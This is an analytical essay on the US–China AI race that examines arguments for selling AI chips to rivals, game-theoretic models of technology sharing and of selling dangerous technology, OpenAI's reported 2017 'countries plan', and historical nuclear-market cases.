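*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first country with sufficiently advanced AI will overpower all others. Its supporters expect AI systems to take over AI research, after which even a small lead would keep growing. Leopold Aschenbrenner has written that a lead of only months could be decisive. If he is right, a sale that lets China reach that level of AI three months sooner could be a disaster, even if China was certain to get there eventually. An official who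 thinks three months don't matter can defend the sale more easily, but then has less reason to describe the race as a struggle for survival.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) makes a related objection to dropping safety rules to stay ahead. He reports that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, and argues that so brief an advantage does not justify giving up permanent safeguards. The shrinking gap makes the substitution claim more plausible, but it also reduces the value of winning the race.

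Some officials avoid the contradiction by changing what winning means. Transformer reports that several of Trump's advisers don't expect AGI soon, and that David Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's. If winning means gaining market share, selling is the way to win. But the loser of an ordinary commercial contest can try again with the next product. That kind of contest doesn't support the much stronger fear behind Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes as an example of race talk.

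Another way to reconcile the two beliefs is to apply them to different products. A government can fear the next generation of AI models and still sell previous-generation chips, as long as those chips, even in large numbers, don't help much in building the new models.

There are also versions of the argument in which sharing really would help a country to win, and each depends on a different fact.

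One reason to share is to keep other countries dependent. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. This helps in a race only if the dependence lasts until the decisive moment and Washington is willing to cut off supplies then. Even so, the chips already delivered would keep working, and Beijing may have used the time to build up its own chip industry. The plan works better with countries that have no prospect of making their own chips, which is true of most third states but not China.

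Sharing can also bring influence, depending on when it happens. Aschenbrenner proposed that once it was clear the United States would win, it should offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. Transformer describes a similar plan from Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", in which a group of democracies would restrict their rivals' access to chips, get ahead, and then offer economic benefits to countries that moved towards democracy. Both plans are consistent because the offer comes while the other side still has no equivalent, and neither supports selling to China today. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would work, since China might start a war before America won, or refuse the terms afterwards.

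The remaining version is that sales fund the seller's own lead. The lead grows only if the revenue speeds up American research by more than the chips speed up Chinese research. If a sale gives America two months and China six, the lead shrinks by four, however large the profit. The revenue goes first to the chipmaker, not to the American laboratories doing the research, and in a shortage those laboratories might have bought the same chips. A sale to a third state with no frontier laboratory might barely speed up Chinese research unless the chips or the models leak. So this defence is much stronger for a data centre in the Gulf than for a shipment to China, as long as the data centre is secure.

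### How talk of a race can start one

In the assurance game, a country that wrongly expects a race can cause one. Suppose China thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that America will hold back. With the payoffs in the second table, China holds back too. Then America publishes a strategy announcing that it intends to win a race for global dominance, and China lowers its estimate to 40 per cent, which makes racing its better choice. American officials see Chinese spending rise and conclude that they were right, although their forecast was false when they made it.

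There is a little evidence of this. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that she was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. This suggests that people on each side use the other side's statements in their own domestic arguments, though it is one person's remark and doesn't show that any Chinese policy changed.

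Exaggerating a rival's abilities can do damage too. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) describes a race in which each competitor divides its effort between performance and safety. A country that overestimates its rival may put too much into performance, which raises the risk of a disaster. A country that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. Accurate information about who is ahead can therefore make a race safer, at least when the gap is wide.

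Sharing can make the race claim used to justify it come true more directly than talk alone can. Talk of a race may give China a reason to build frontier AI, but a shipment of training chips also gives it the means. If Washington sells the chips because China will reach the frontier anyway, and Chinese laboratories then use them to reach it, the sellers will seem to have been right. Checking this would require an estimate, made before the sale, of what those laboratories could have done without the chips.

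American rhetoric is only part of the cause. China's State Council announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to that announcement. China also has ordinary economic and military reasons to want better AI. A claim that countries are racing can therefore be partly true when somebody first makes it and become truer because people act on it.

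### Is China racing to AGI?

The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has made the best-known case that China is not racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", he says that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. As Rendall and colleagues quote him, the story that China is racing "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks the story is dangerous because it encourages developers to cut corners on safety and because it could become true. He disputes that China is already competing for a decisive advantage, but according to the extracts in Amadori and colleagues, he finds it plausible that at some point AI could let the leader make its advantage permanent.

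Much of the evidence comes from Chinese government publications. The Transformer article, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, says that China's most detailed national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is mainly about using AI across the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also made no concerted attempt to pool the country's compute, which the article describes as necessary for any serious state-led AGI project.

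Chinese companies have stated more ambitious goals than these documents do. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but their companies have spent far less on it than American companies have. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. This comparison is suggestive, but China may be spending less because it lacks money and chips, so its low spending is weak evidence of what it would do if it had more of them.

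Rendall and colleagues reach a similar but more cautious conclusion in a paper from October 2026. The three risks in their title are that America could lose the race, that it could provoke a war, and that humans could lose control of AI. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they say that China isn't obviously acting, "at any rate in public", as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. They add that Washington has hardly acted as if it were committed to a race either, since it has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. But a secret programme could look the same from outside, and if Beijing does tighten exports of its best models, as The American Conservative reported it might, the comparison with the nuclear race will be harder to dismiss.

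Other observers think the race has begun. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled races, one among a few companies and the other between the two superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement. Amadori and colleagues, who cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, also list some evidence of growing interest from the Chinese government. It has announced a trillion-yuan investment in AI and robotics, and has reportedly warned leading AI specialists not to travel to the United States.

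Part of the disagreement is about what China is racing to do. Most of the evidence fits a China that is competing hard to put AI into factories, robots and phones, but not trying to be the first to build AGI. If so, the claim that China will supply everyday AI to other countries is better supported than "China will build AGI anyway", because its government has asked for cheap and widely used AI.

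The motives of American companies don't settle the matter. Transformer documents how they have used the race for their own purposes. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead, and OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan. The people warning against the race story have backers too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded think tanks that influenced President Biden's export controls.

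The US government holds that the country must win the race, and there is a better argument for this than its slogans. A government will waste money and take unnecessary risks if it wrongly believes China is racing. But because chip factories and power stations take years to build, a government that wrongly believes China is holding back may discover its mistake too late to catch up. In both tables, the country that holds back alone gets nothing. Even Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race, although they consider such certainty implausible and think America can influence what China does.

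However, this argument is a reason not to sell chips to China. If there is a serious chance that China will start racing later, selling it chips now gives it a head start. A government that builds faster because China might race can't reasonably ignore that possibility when it decides what to sell.

Amodei's position in September 2026 has the same implication. He called for the industry to slow the pace of frontier development, but said that the American lead over China limits any slowdown. If the lead were nine months, America could slow down by six months for safety and still be three months ahead. If chip sales cut the lead to five months, the same slowdown would put America behind. Aschenbrenner argued similarly in 2024 that a healthy lead would let America use part of it to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has shown little concern for making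 such systems safe, so it might keep the lead and never use it for that purpose. The lead also limits a slowdown only if America slows down alone. If China slowed down too, and each side could check on the other, both could take longer.

### The formal case for sharing with a rival

*The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), makes the most careful argument for giving technology to a rival. It models a bargain in which the country that is behind stops pursuing the most dangerous technology and the leader shares some of its other discoveries in return. This argument doesn't assume that the rival will get the shared technology anyway. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons.

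In the model, two states do research over many rounds. Each round of research lowers a state's payoff by 1 and produces a discovery with probability ν. A discovery is worth α per round. The leader gets all of this if only it has the discovery, and each state gets α/2 if both have it. Sharing a discovery therefore transfers α/2 per round from the leader to the other state.

Each discovery that is new to both states has a probability θ of being transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then gains τ in every later round, and the loser loses κ. Research causes an accident with probability φ in each round, and both states lose λ from every accident. Stafford and Trager assume that a discovery the leader has already tested is safe to pass on, so the recipient avoids repeating the leader's mistakes.

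Under the bargain, the lagging state does no research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it hands over one older discovery, which keeps the gap constant. The leader doesn't share the last step to transformative AI. If the leader stops sharing or the lagging state starts doing research, the deal ends for good and each state does whatever is best for it without a deal, which usually means racing.

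The leading state is certain to reach transformative AI first, and it suffers fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting. In exchange, it gives up half the value of the discoveries it shares. The lagging state gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research, but gives up its chance of winning the race.

Whether both accept depends on how far apart they are. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a discovery is worth 0.9 a round, research succeeds 40 per cent of the time, and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being transformative AI. Winning is worth 1 a round and losing costs 4. The expected cost of accidents to each state is 0.25 a round if one state does research and 0.5 if both do. The results are:

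| Discoveries by which the leader is ahead | Does the leader accept? | Does the lagging state accept? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No, it has a good chance of winning | Race |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Sharing |
| 3 or more | No, it will probably win anyway | Yes | Race |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. The lagging state must be close enough to worry the leader but not so close that it would rather try to win. A bargain can be easier to reach when the stakes are high. If the penalty for losing is only 1 per round in this example, the leader refuses to share however close the lagging state is, because it has less to fear from a race.

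Other assumptions give different results. A state that is far enough behind may give up without receiving anything if everyday AI discoveries are worth little. If they are worth a great deal, both states keep doing research and no bargain holds. A leader that is far ahead may still want to share if accidents in the other country would do serious harm to everyone. Applying the model to America and China therefore requires knowing the size of the gap, the value of everyday discoveries and the harm accidents would do, and people disagree about all three.

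The leader could offer money instead of technology, but in some cases only sharing works. If the leader pays its rival not to do research, the gap keeps growing until the rival is no longer a threat, and then the leader can stop paying. The rival foresees this and refuses the deal. Shared technology keeps the rival close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its word. An uncomfortable consequence is that the bargain holds only as long as the rival remains dangerous.

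In the model, a sharing deal can sometimes hold without verification. The basic version assumes that each side can see everything the other does. In one extension, Stafford and Trager let the lagging state do research in secret while it still receives technology. It can't make much use of its secret discoveries without revealing them, and an accident would also expose the research. For some parameter values the state would cheat, and the leader, expecting this, would never agree to share. But if transformative AI is probably many rounds away, or accidents are common or damaging, cheating isn't worth it, and the leader can share without being able to check.

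In another extension, the lagging state can't see what the leader has discovered. The leader then has to share one discovery every fixed number of rounds, whether or not it has made a new one. This can work too, but bad luck can end it, because a leader that has made no progress may have nothing left to share, and its rival can't tell this from cheating.

*The IAEA Solution* supports the claim that neither side needs perfect monitoring, but each extension of its model assumes that only one side is unable to monitor the other. Stafford and Trager expect that a real agreement would often need some way to detect large-scale cheating. They also leave open how to count a "unit" of knowledge, although they suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date.

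The bargain is a form of the argument that sharing would calm the rivalry, so anyone who cites it has to replace "China will do it anyway" with "China will do it unless we share." An ordinary chip sale is not such a bargain, because the buyer promises no restraint and can use the chips for the research that the bargain is supposed to stop.

Closing the gap could also be a mistake. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a companion model in which, if the competitors are only moderately hostile or the lagging state isn't very capable, the lagging state leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader. Generous sharing might then lead to the use of a technology that nobody has yet made safe.

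Even under a well-designed bargain, Beijing, as the lagging state, would have to accept coming second for good. If the dominance doctrine is right, that could leave it at the winner's mercy. The model leaves out sabotage, war and countries other than the two rivals. Stafford and Trager point out that a deal that suits two rivals may be bad for everybody else, and that it may be better to ban the most dangerous research entirely.

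Knowledge about safety is easier to share. Rendall and colleagues argue that no country benefits if a rival loses control of its AI, so each has a reason to publish methods for keeping AI under control, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks for nuclear weapons. That reason holds even if China is racing and will not stop. But a method that makes an AI system more obedient may also make it more useful to an army, so a government would still have to decide which methods to share.

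## Sellers who play governments against one another

A seller who tells a government "if you don't pay, China will get it" may be predicting what China will do or threatening to sell to China. In 2017 the leaders of OpenAI discussed a plan that, by several accounts, relied on the threat. Aschenbrenner had heard of the plan second-hand when he called the China argument familiar. In "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" (New Yorker, April 2026), Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz investigated it through interviews with people who were there and documents from the time. The people involved still disagree about what the plan was.

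### The countries plan

In 2017, OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory with about 60 employees and was short of money. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and now its president, testified in court in 2026 that the founders had "intense" discussions in autumn 2017 about raising more for AGI, Local News Matters reported. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, had hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser.

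Hedley gave the executives a presentation on how to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. He suggested that OpenAI could bring AI laboratories into a coalition, which might eventually work with an international body like NATO to make sure companies introduced the technology safely. As Hedley remembers it, Brockman didn't see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors, and kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

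According to Farrow and Marantz, Brockman suggested that OpenAI could make money by getting the great powers, including China and Russia, to compete for its technology, possibly in an auction. People at the company came to call this the "countries plan". PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and now head of policy at Anthropic, on the plan's aim. He described "a prisoner's dilemma" in which every country would have to pay OpenAI, and said that this made refusing to pay "kind of dangerous".

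Hedley was appalled that the company would consider selling such a destructive technology to Vladimir Putin. He hoped his colleagues would drop the idea, but the executives reportedly became more enthusiastic and discussed it with at least one potential donor. A junior researcher who heard about it at a company meeting remembers thinking it was insane. Several employees then talked about quitting, and the leaders abandoned the plan later that month. Hedley believes the prospect of losing staff mattered more to Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, than the risk of a war between great powers.

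The evidence for this account is uneven. Farrow and Marantz cite interviews and records from the time for Brockman's proposal, and participants and documents for the executives' growing enthusiasm. Clark's explanation of the aim and the junior researcher's reaction are recollections. The reasoning that playing powers against one another had worked for nuclear weapons comes from Hedley, who presented it as his impression of what his colleagues thought. His explanation of why Altman gave up the plan is also his opinion of Altman's motives.

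OpenAI told the New Yorker that this account of the plan was "ridiculous" and that at most "ideas were batted around at a high level" about ways to encourage cooperation between nations. In the WNYC Studios radio interview *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said the company also described the plan as one of many ideas it had considered for a time. Marantz added that one of the company's defences was that it had talked about giving AGI to these countries, not selling it.

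Brockman denies ever wanting to auction AI to hostile powers and says he had something more collaborative in mind, according to Marantz in a podcast interview transcribed in StationLM's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies* (2026). Marantz said the discussions began with the Baruch Plan, America's 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy, and gradually turned into a fundraising pitch. In one version, every power would have an equivalent arsenal, so that none would dare attack. Marantz said everyone in the room agreed that some version of the plan had existed, but they remembered it differently.

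The Wall Street Journal gives a similar account, based on interviews with current and former employees and people close to the leaders. In this account, which To Vima republished, Hedley's presentation gave Brockman the idea that OpenAI could raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which governments, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, so as not to destabilise the world order. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China amounted to treason, and he considered resigning.

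The Atlantic published a newer account, which IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026) covered at the end of September. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *AI技術險賣給中俄！OpenAI黑歷史曝光 阿莫戴出走催生Anthropic*, summarises it in more detail. In this account, Brockman and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever first imagined an international alliance that would share the benefits of AGI and manage its risks. This later became a scheme for the American, Chinese and Russian governments to bid for rights to OpenAI's future AGI. The two men reportedly reasoned that OpenAI might one day be forced to hand the technology to Xi Jinping and Putin, so it might as well profit first, while it needed the money.

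If that report is accurate, the plan relied on an unusual form of the "they will get it anyway" argument. Brockman and Sutskever expected China to get AGI from OpenAI itself, rather than build it or buy it from somebody else. OpenAI could have tried to make that outcome less likely, for instance by asking the American government for protection.

The accounts also disagree about why the plan ended. The New Yorker says staff threatened to leave, while The Atlantic says a large investment from Microsoft made the plan unnecessary. Microsoft first invested in 2019, so if The New Yorker has the dates right, that money can't be why the leaders first dropped the plan, although it may explain why nobody revived it.

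Several of the harshest witnesses have a stake in the story. Amodei and Clark left OpenAI to start a competitor, and both companies have been preparing to sell shares to the public. Marantz said he and Farrow had watched for rivals using the press to attack OpenAI, and felt confident about this episode because the participants agreed it had happened. That agreement is better evidence that there was a plan than that any particular description of it is accurate.

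Brockman's and Clark's versions differ mainly in what a country would get for its money. If every major power received AGI on equal terms, a country that paid nothing would have no special reason to be afraid. Clark's version works only if a country that doesn't pay risks being left without AGI while its rivals get it. The Security Council version could work either way, depending on what would have happened to a power that refused.

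Zvi Mowshowitz points out that brainstorming an idea is different from attempting it. Telling an outside donor about the plan went a little beyond brainstorming. But none of these accounts describes OpenAI making an offer to any government, and in 2017 it had no AGI to sell.

### The "AGI Manhattan Project"

Farrow and Marantz also describe a pitch that Altman did make to a government. In 2017, he warned American intelligence officials that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way in China. OpenAI, he said, would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When officials asked for his source, he answered, "I've heard things", according to Futurism's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*.

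*Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that Altman repeated the claim at several meetings and promised evidence that he never supplied. Officials investigated and found no sign of such a project. One told the New Yorker that it "was just being used as a sales pitch". Neither Kanchwala nor Futurism reports a reply from Altman.

Futurism goes further and says an official concluded that Altman had made it all up. The quoted remark doesn't quite support this, because a salesman can repeat a rumour he believes. Altman might, for instance, have heard exaggerated reports of China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI. But that was a public plan to develop an industry, not a secret crash programme to build AGI, and Altman was asking for billions based on a claim he couldn't support. The officials didn't find a project, which doesn't prove that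 none existed, but they were better placed than he was to find one.

In May 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he thought the world needed a Manhattan Project for AI, and the idea became OpenAI. Two years later, he was telling officials that China had such a project.

Altman was asking Washington to pay for its own side of a race. Unlike the countries plan, his pitch included no threat to sell anything to China. But in both cases, OpenAI could hope to get more money if the customer was more afraid of its rival.

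### How a seller collects from buyers who get nothing

Two decades earlier, the economists Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti had worked out the logic of such a scheme in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (1996). They studied how a seller can earn the most when a sale to one buyer harms the others. They found that the seller can collect money even from buyers who get nothing, and sometimes earns the most by selling to nobody. No account of the countries plan says that anyone at OpenAI used the paper, but it shows why such a plan might work.

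A bidder can skip an ordinary auction without losing anything, but skipping the sale of a nuclear weapon doesn't protect a state, because a rival may buy it. Jehiel and colleagues remark that the buyers can't "escape to the moon". The outcome for a state that refuses to take part therefore depends on what the seller does next, and the seller can make refusal as unpleasant as possible.

Suppose two states, A and B, each value the object at 10, and each would lose 30 if the other got it. In a simple bidding war, A would pay up to 40, which is 10 to have the object and 30 to keep it from B. B would bid as much, so the seller gets 40. Three-quarters of that price is unrelated to how useful the object is to the winner.

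The seller can do better by selling to neither. It first announces these rules:

- If both states take part, the seller keeps the object and each pays slightly less than 30.
- If only one takes part, it gets the object for slightly less than 10.
- If neither takes part, the seller keeps the object and nobody pays.

If "slightly less" means 1 less, the payments are 29 and 9. The table shows how each state fares compared with no deal, with A's result first.

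| | B takes part | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A takes part | −29, −29 | 1, −30 |
| A refuses | −30, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B joins, A loses 29 by joining and 30 by refusing. If B refuses, A gains 1 by joining and nothing by refusing. So A should join either way, and so should B. Each then pays 29 and gets nothing, although both would have been better off if neither had joined. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as in Clark's description of OpenAI's plan. The seller gets 58, and can bring this as close to 60 as it likes by reducing the discount.

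In general, if every possible buyer values the object at less than the total harm its ownership would do to the others, the seller earns most by keeping the object and charging each buyer for what the paper calls its "worst fear". This is the loss the buyer would suffer if its most threatening rival got the object. In the example, the harm is 30 and the valuation is 10, so the seller should keep the object.

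With more buyers, the scheme can work even when each one wants the object more than it fears a rival having it. Suppose five states each value the object at 10 and lose 5 if another gets it. A single sale brings in 15, because the buyer will pay 10 to own the object and 5 more to keep it from the others. But a sale would harm the other four states by a total of 20, so the seller does better by collecting 5 from each of the five and selling to none, which brings in 25.

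Jehiel and colleagues call this result efficient because it gives the highest total benefit when the seller's income is included. But in the two-state example, the buyers end up nearly 60 worse off than they would be if the seller had nothing to sell.

The seller also has more reason to stress the danger from a rival than to praise its product. If each state valued the object at 20 instead of 10, the seller would still earn most by keeping it and would still collect 60. If each feared a loss of 40 instead of 30, the seller would collect 80. The paper treats the buyers' fears as fixed, so it doesn't cover a seller who tries to increase them. But it shows what a seller could gain from an alarming story about a rival, true or not.

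Sellers rarely know exactly how much their customers want something or how much harm they would do with it. The paper considers two buyers for whom both numbers are private and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller then earns most by selling only if a buyer values the object at 0.75 or more. If ownership harmed nobody, that threshold would be 0.5. Each buyer pays at least 0.375, even with no chance of getting the object. The seller can expect to earn about 1.11 in total, whereas the best auction without the harm would bring in about 0.42.

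A seller that knows everything sells only if the buyer gains more than the others lose. But when buyers have private information, one who values the object at 0.8 and would do 0.9 of harm can still win, because the seller sets its price by the average harm and can't see what this buyer would do. This is a serious weakness if the object is AGI and the bidders are governments that hide their military plans.

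### If the rival can get it elsewhere

The scheme depends on buyers believing that the seller controls whether their rivals get the technology. This is nearly the opposite of "China will do it anyway". If a rival will get an equivalent from someone else, a buyer gains nothing by paying this seller to turn that rival away.

In the example, let *s* be the chance that a state's rival gets an equivalent whatever the seller does. Keeping the object from the rival then prevents an expected loss of 30(1 − *s*) instead of 30. Assuming that owning the object is still worth 10, the seller can collect 60(1 − *s*) by selling to nobody, or 10 + 30(1 − *s*) by selling to one state.

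| Chance that the rival gets an equivalent anyway | Revenue from selling to neither | Revenue from selling to one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 40 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 |
| 90% | 6 | 13 |
| 100% | 0 | 10 |

Above about 67 per cent, the seller does better with an ordinary sale. At 100 per cent, it can charge only what the object is worth to the buyer.

So OpenAI could not sensibly have made both of its 2017 pitches to the same government. If China already had a Manhattan Project likely to succeed, paying OpenAI to withhold AGI from China would have done little for Washington. OpenAI could then have offered only to help America keep up. The reasoning that The Atlantic attributes to Brockman and Sutskever has the same problem, because a government would pay little to keep AGI from Russia if it knew the seller expected to hand it to Russia eventually.

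### Ukraine's missiles

Jehiel and colleagues based their model on Ukraine, which inherited a large nuclear arsenal when the Soviet Union broke up, including 176 intercontinental missiles. The United States and Russia had no use for these old weapons. But several other countries, some in the Middle East, wanted nuclear material or complete weapons, and both powers greatly feared that Ukraine's weapons would spread.

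Ukraine agreed to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. By the time of the paper, it had dismantled its smaller, tactical weapons and begun dismantling the long-range ones. The United States first pledged $175 million. In 1994, it gave $350 million in economic aid and $350 million for dismantling weapons, and President Clinton added $200 million. Ukraine quickly became the fourth-largest recipient of American aid. Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt, and Ukraine asked for a total of $3 billion to finish dismantling its weapons.

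As in the model, Ukraine sold nothing and was paid by the states that a sale would have harmed. The case fits the model less well in other ways. The United States and Russia weren't competing for the missiles, and the paper doesn't claim that Ukraine threatened to sell them. Ukraine also had a good reason to give them up for nothing. According to an estimate the paper cites, keeping the arsenal working would have cost more than $5 billion a year, and Ukraine asked for $3 billion. The payments may therefore have helped persuade a country already inclined to disarm. The paper claims only that the model adds an economic element to Ukraine's strategy.

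In its other example, China was the seller, and it too got something valuable for not making a sale. In 1994, China signed an agreement not to sell its M-9 and M-11 missiles to Arab countries, and the United States lifted a year-old embargo on satellite exports to China.

### What the scheme needs, and what defeats it

The seller must be able to commit to its rules, as Jehiel and colleagues assume it can. It has to promise to keep the object once both buyers have paid and to sell to one if the other refuses, but both promises are hard to believe.

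A seller who has collected nearly 60 for keeping the object still has it and could earn more by selling it. Buyers who expect this will not pay. Ukraine solved this problem by destroying its missiles. An AI laboratory can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a model's weights, and its researchers would still know how to train another. The paper also assumes a single object that only one buyer can own. A laboratory can copy its model, so even a buyer who paid for exclusive rights would have to trust the laboratory not to sell the model again.

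The threat to sell may be no easier to believe. In 2017, OpenAI would have had to be willing to supply Moscow or Beijing if Washington refused to pay. Jehiel and colleagues acknowledge that a seller may not want to carry out such a threat when the time comes. In the example, the buyer that cooperates pays only about 10, so a seller that would lose more than 10 by supplying it cannot credibly threaten to do so.

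Employees can hurt a company that plans such a sale by leaving. OpenAI depended on a few dozen people whom competitors wanted to hire, and some of them reportedly preferred quitting to helping sell AGI to Putin. A laboratory that lost its best researchers over a plan to sell AGI to Russia might never build it. This protection is unreliable because employees must find out about the plan in time and care enough to leave. It also weakens as a company grows and can replace people more easily.

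The buyers can defeat the scheme by agreeing not to take part. In the example, both states save nearly 30 if both refuse, but each then has a small incentive to accept the seller's offer secretly. Jehiel and colleagues show that no agreement to refuse will hold unless buyers can pay one another. If they can, an agreement exists that leaves them all better off, except when one of them values the object far more than anything else at stake. But if the seller knows what the buyers have agreed, it can always design an offer that tempts some of them to break the agreement.

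According to the paper, the United States and Russia could probably cooperate over Ukraine, but it was harder to imagine America paying Middle Eastern states not to buy weapons. Washington and Beijing would face a similar difficulty over AI. Each would need a way to know that the other had not made a private deal with the seller, and would need to expect a penalty for making one itself.

Hedley's original proposal could have helped, because governments that coordinated through an international body would have been harder to play against one another, and a coalition of laboratories might have stopped its members from offering AGI to the highest bidder. Altman returned to a similar idea in a recent talk to employees. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that he described three proposals for developing AI safely, including an agency modelled on the International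 Atomic Energy Agency, which OpenAI had publicly suggested in May 2023. Inc. Russia's more detailed account of the talk notes that such a body would depend on the cooperation of countries that build advanced models, including China.

A government can also remove the threat by law, because an American company that is barred from dealing with Beijing can't frighten Washington by offering to. In the example, it could charge Washington at most 10. In 2017, American export controls had no rule written for AI models, so a company could at least imagine such a sale. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic suggests that the government would now step in quickly.

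A ban works only if the company believes the government will enforce it. If officials often grant exceptions, the company can threaten to apply for one and argue that its sales to China will pay for the research America needs. A national ban also does little about sellers based in other countries. An American ban would not have stopped Ukraine from selling its missiles, which is why Washington had to pay.

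## Buyers who threaten to turn to China: the Gulf deals

A buyer can use a rival supplier as leverage, much as a seller can use a rival customer. A buyer can easily say it will go to China, and a supplier may cut its price or drop its conditions if it believes the threat. In May 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy large numbers of AI chips. Officials defended the deals by saying that both countries would otherwise turn to Huawei. The Gulf states' leverage depended on what Huawei could actually have sold them.

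### When a second supplier changes the terms

Suppose a deal is worth 100 in total, and the buyer and seller are equally patient. If neither has anyone else to deal with, each should get 50.

Now a second supplier makes the buyer an offer worth 30. The buyer may threaten to take it, but the seller knows the buyer would be giving up 50 to get 30, so the split stays at 50 each. If the second offer is worth 60, the buyer would leave unless the seller matched it. The seller therefore gives the buyer 60 and keeps 40, which is still better than losing the sale. An outside option is what a party would get by dealing with someone else, and it changes the result only if it is better than what that party would get by staying. Economists call this the outside-option principle.

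The seller may have an outside option too. In a chip shortage, Nvidia can usually find another customer. If that customer would give it 60, the first buyer can get only 40.

The buyer's terms also depend on what it has while the talks go on. Suppose it already gets 30 from Chinese equipment and would give that up only on signing the new deal. Delay then hurts it less, and the two sides evenly split only the 70 that the deal adds, so the buyer ends up with 30 plus 35, or 65. Equipment a buyer already uses can therefore improve its terms even when an equally valuable offer from a new supplier would not.

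All this assumes that the seller knows what the other offer is worth. If it is worth 30 but the seller believes it is worth 60, the seller gives away 10 more than it needs to. Buyers therefore have an incentive to exaggerate their other offers. An official on the seller's side who publicly overstates the buyer's alternatives helps the buyer get better terms.

### How India bought its reactors

Eliza Gheorghe, a political scientist at Bilkent University, studies this tactic in the nuclear trade in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019). She argues that competition between suppliers explains much of how nuclear weapons spread. Each supplier fears losing customers to the others, so buyers can start a bidding war and get lower prices, better equipment and looser rules on how they use it. A supplier that insists on inspections may lose the contract to one that doesn't. The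 buyer doesn't even have to mention the competition, because every supplier knows about it. The tactic is impossible only when there is a single seller, which Gheorghe says has hardly ever been the case in the nuclear market.

India was good at playing nuclear suppliers against one another. In July 1955, while the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay, the head of India's nuclear programme, Homi Bhabha, accepted an invitation to Moscow. Indian officials would neither confirm nor deny that they had a Soviet deal, and later volunteered details of what the Soviet Union could provide. They also told Western suppliers just enough about one another's offers. The British feared that they were "running a bad third to the French and the Americans", and in 1955 they gave India the design for a better reactor than the one France had proposed.

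The US government had decided that it could best influence how buyers used nuclear technology by selling it to them itself. This failed in India, where the government refused international safeguards on the facilities it imported. A Canadian reactor and American reprocessing technology were then essential to making the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test.

Gheorghe argues that great powers can stop buyers from doing this by forming a cartel, whose members all sell on the same terms or not at all. But they can form one only if their own rivalry is mild enough for them to cooperate. After India's test, the United States and the Soviet Union began setting up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricted sales of the plants that make bomb material. Her counts fit the argument:

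| Period | Great powers | States that acquired nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Two, in intense rivalry | 7 |
| 1975–1990 | Two, in milder rivalry | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | One | 1, while South Africa gave its weapons up |

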